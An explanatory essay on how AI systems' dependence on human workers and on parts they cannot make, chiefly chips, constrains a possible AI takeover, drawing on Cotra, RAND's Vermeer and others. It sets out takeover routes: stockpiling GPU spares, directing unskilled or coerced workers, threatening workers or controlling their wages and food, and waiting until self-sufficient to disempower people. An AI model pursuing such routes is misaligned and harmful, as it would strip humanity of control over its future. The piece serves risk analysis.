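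A factory that maintains itself without expanding uses up its stock of parts it can't make more slowly than one that grows, but it still stops when the last spare of an essential part fails. The share of its own parts that a system can make, measured by weight, is a misleading guide to its independence, because a chip weighs almost nothing and chip factories are among the hardest to build. An AI system that could make its own steel, concrete, cables and solar panels would still lose computing capacity as its chips failed if it couldn't make new ones.

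### Large stocks and small workforces

Vitamin parts, the components a system cannot make for itself, are often light, which makes them easy to stockpile. If a cluster of 100,000 GPUs loses 4% of its GPUs a year, it needs 80,000 spares to stay at full size for 20 years. At 9% a year, it needs 180,000. One or two extra clusters' worth of stored chips would give an AI two decades to learn to make its own, if the chips did not degrade in storage and the AI could maintain its power and cooling.

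An AI could also depend on a small number of people. Cotra asked Lee to imagine unskilled workers wearing earpieces and head-mounted cameras who did whatever an AI told them. The AI would supply the expertise, so it wouldn't need trained chip engineers. Lee thought such a society might be possible a decade or more before robots could replace people completely, although he hoped nobody would put up with it. He thought it would need far more than a thousand people, probably tens of millions.

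The number of workers an AI would need affects how much bargaining power they have. Tens of millions of people in many countries would be hard to control in secret. Cotra argued that if an AI needed only thousands or hundreds, coerced people or willing helpers might be enough for a takeover.

### What the dependence protects against

Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the research institute RAND, studied how AI might cause human extinction. According to ConsumerAffairs' *RAND Scientist*, he concluded that an AI would need to aim for extinction, control the means of causing it, get people to help while it stayed hidden, and keep operating after society collapsed.

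An AI that still needs people to maintain it has a reason not to kill everyone suddenly. But this deters only an AI that has long-term goals and understands what it depends on. One online commenter imagined a less capable system that seizes computers and power supplies without planning ahead, causes a disaster, and breaks down only later, when nobody is left alive to maintain it.

AI systems' dependence on human workers offers little protection against harm that leaves enough technicians alive. A pandemic that killed a tenth of humanity would be among the worst disasters in history, but most power stations could probably still find staff. This dependence may also give an AI a reason to threaten workers, or to take control of their food and wages.

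An AI could wait until it no longer depended on people. In a reply to RAND, the Existential Risk Observatory pointed out that once people had permanently lost control, an AI would have billions of years to carry out its plans. Cotra thinks AI could take over and keep control while people still did important physical jobs, so she warns against delaying safety measures until self-sufficient AI exists.

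*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) distinguishes human extinction from irreversible collapse and from permanent disempowerment, in which people lose all real influence over the future and any way to regain it. Disempowerment could happen gradually as people hand over more decisions, and they might stay alive and even prosper. An AI that still needed human labour could therefore disempower people without endangering its own upkeep.

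Any protection this dependence gives people will shrink as companies automate mines, factories and power stations. Yamakawa suggested that people might deliberately delay AI's self-sufficiency to keep their bargaining power, but he worried that this could make relations with AI more hostile. Delay would also mean giving up profitable automation, and a company that held back might lose business to competitors that automated.

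Cotra wants researchers to map the whole process of producing and running AI, count the people it needs, and track that number over time. She guesses that it needs tens of millions of people today. The count would need to cover scattered jobs as well as large workplaces, because an AI could run nearly every chip factory and still depend on a few hundred people who repair one kind of pump.
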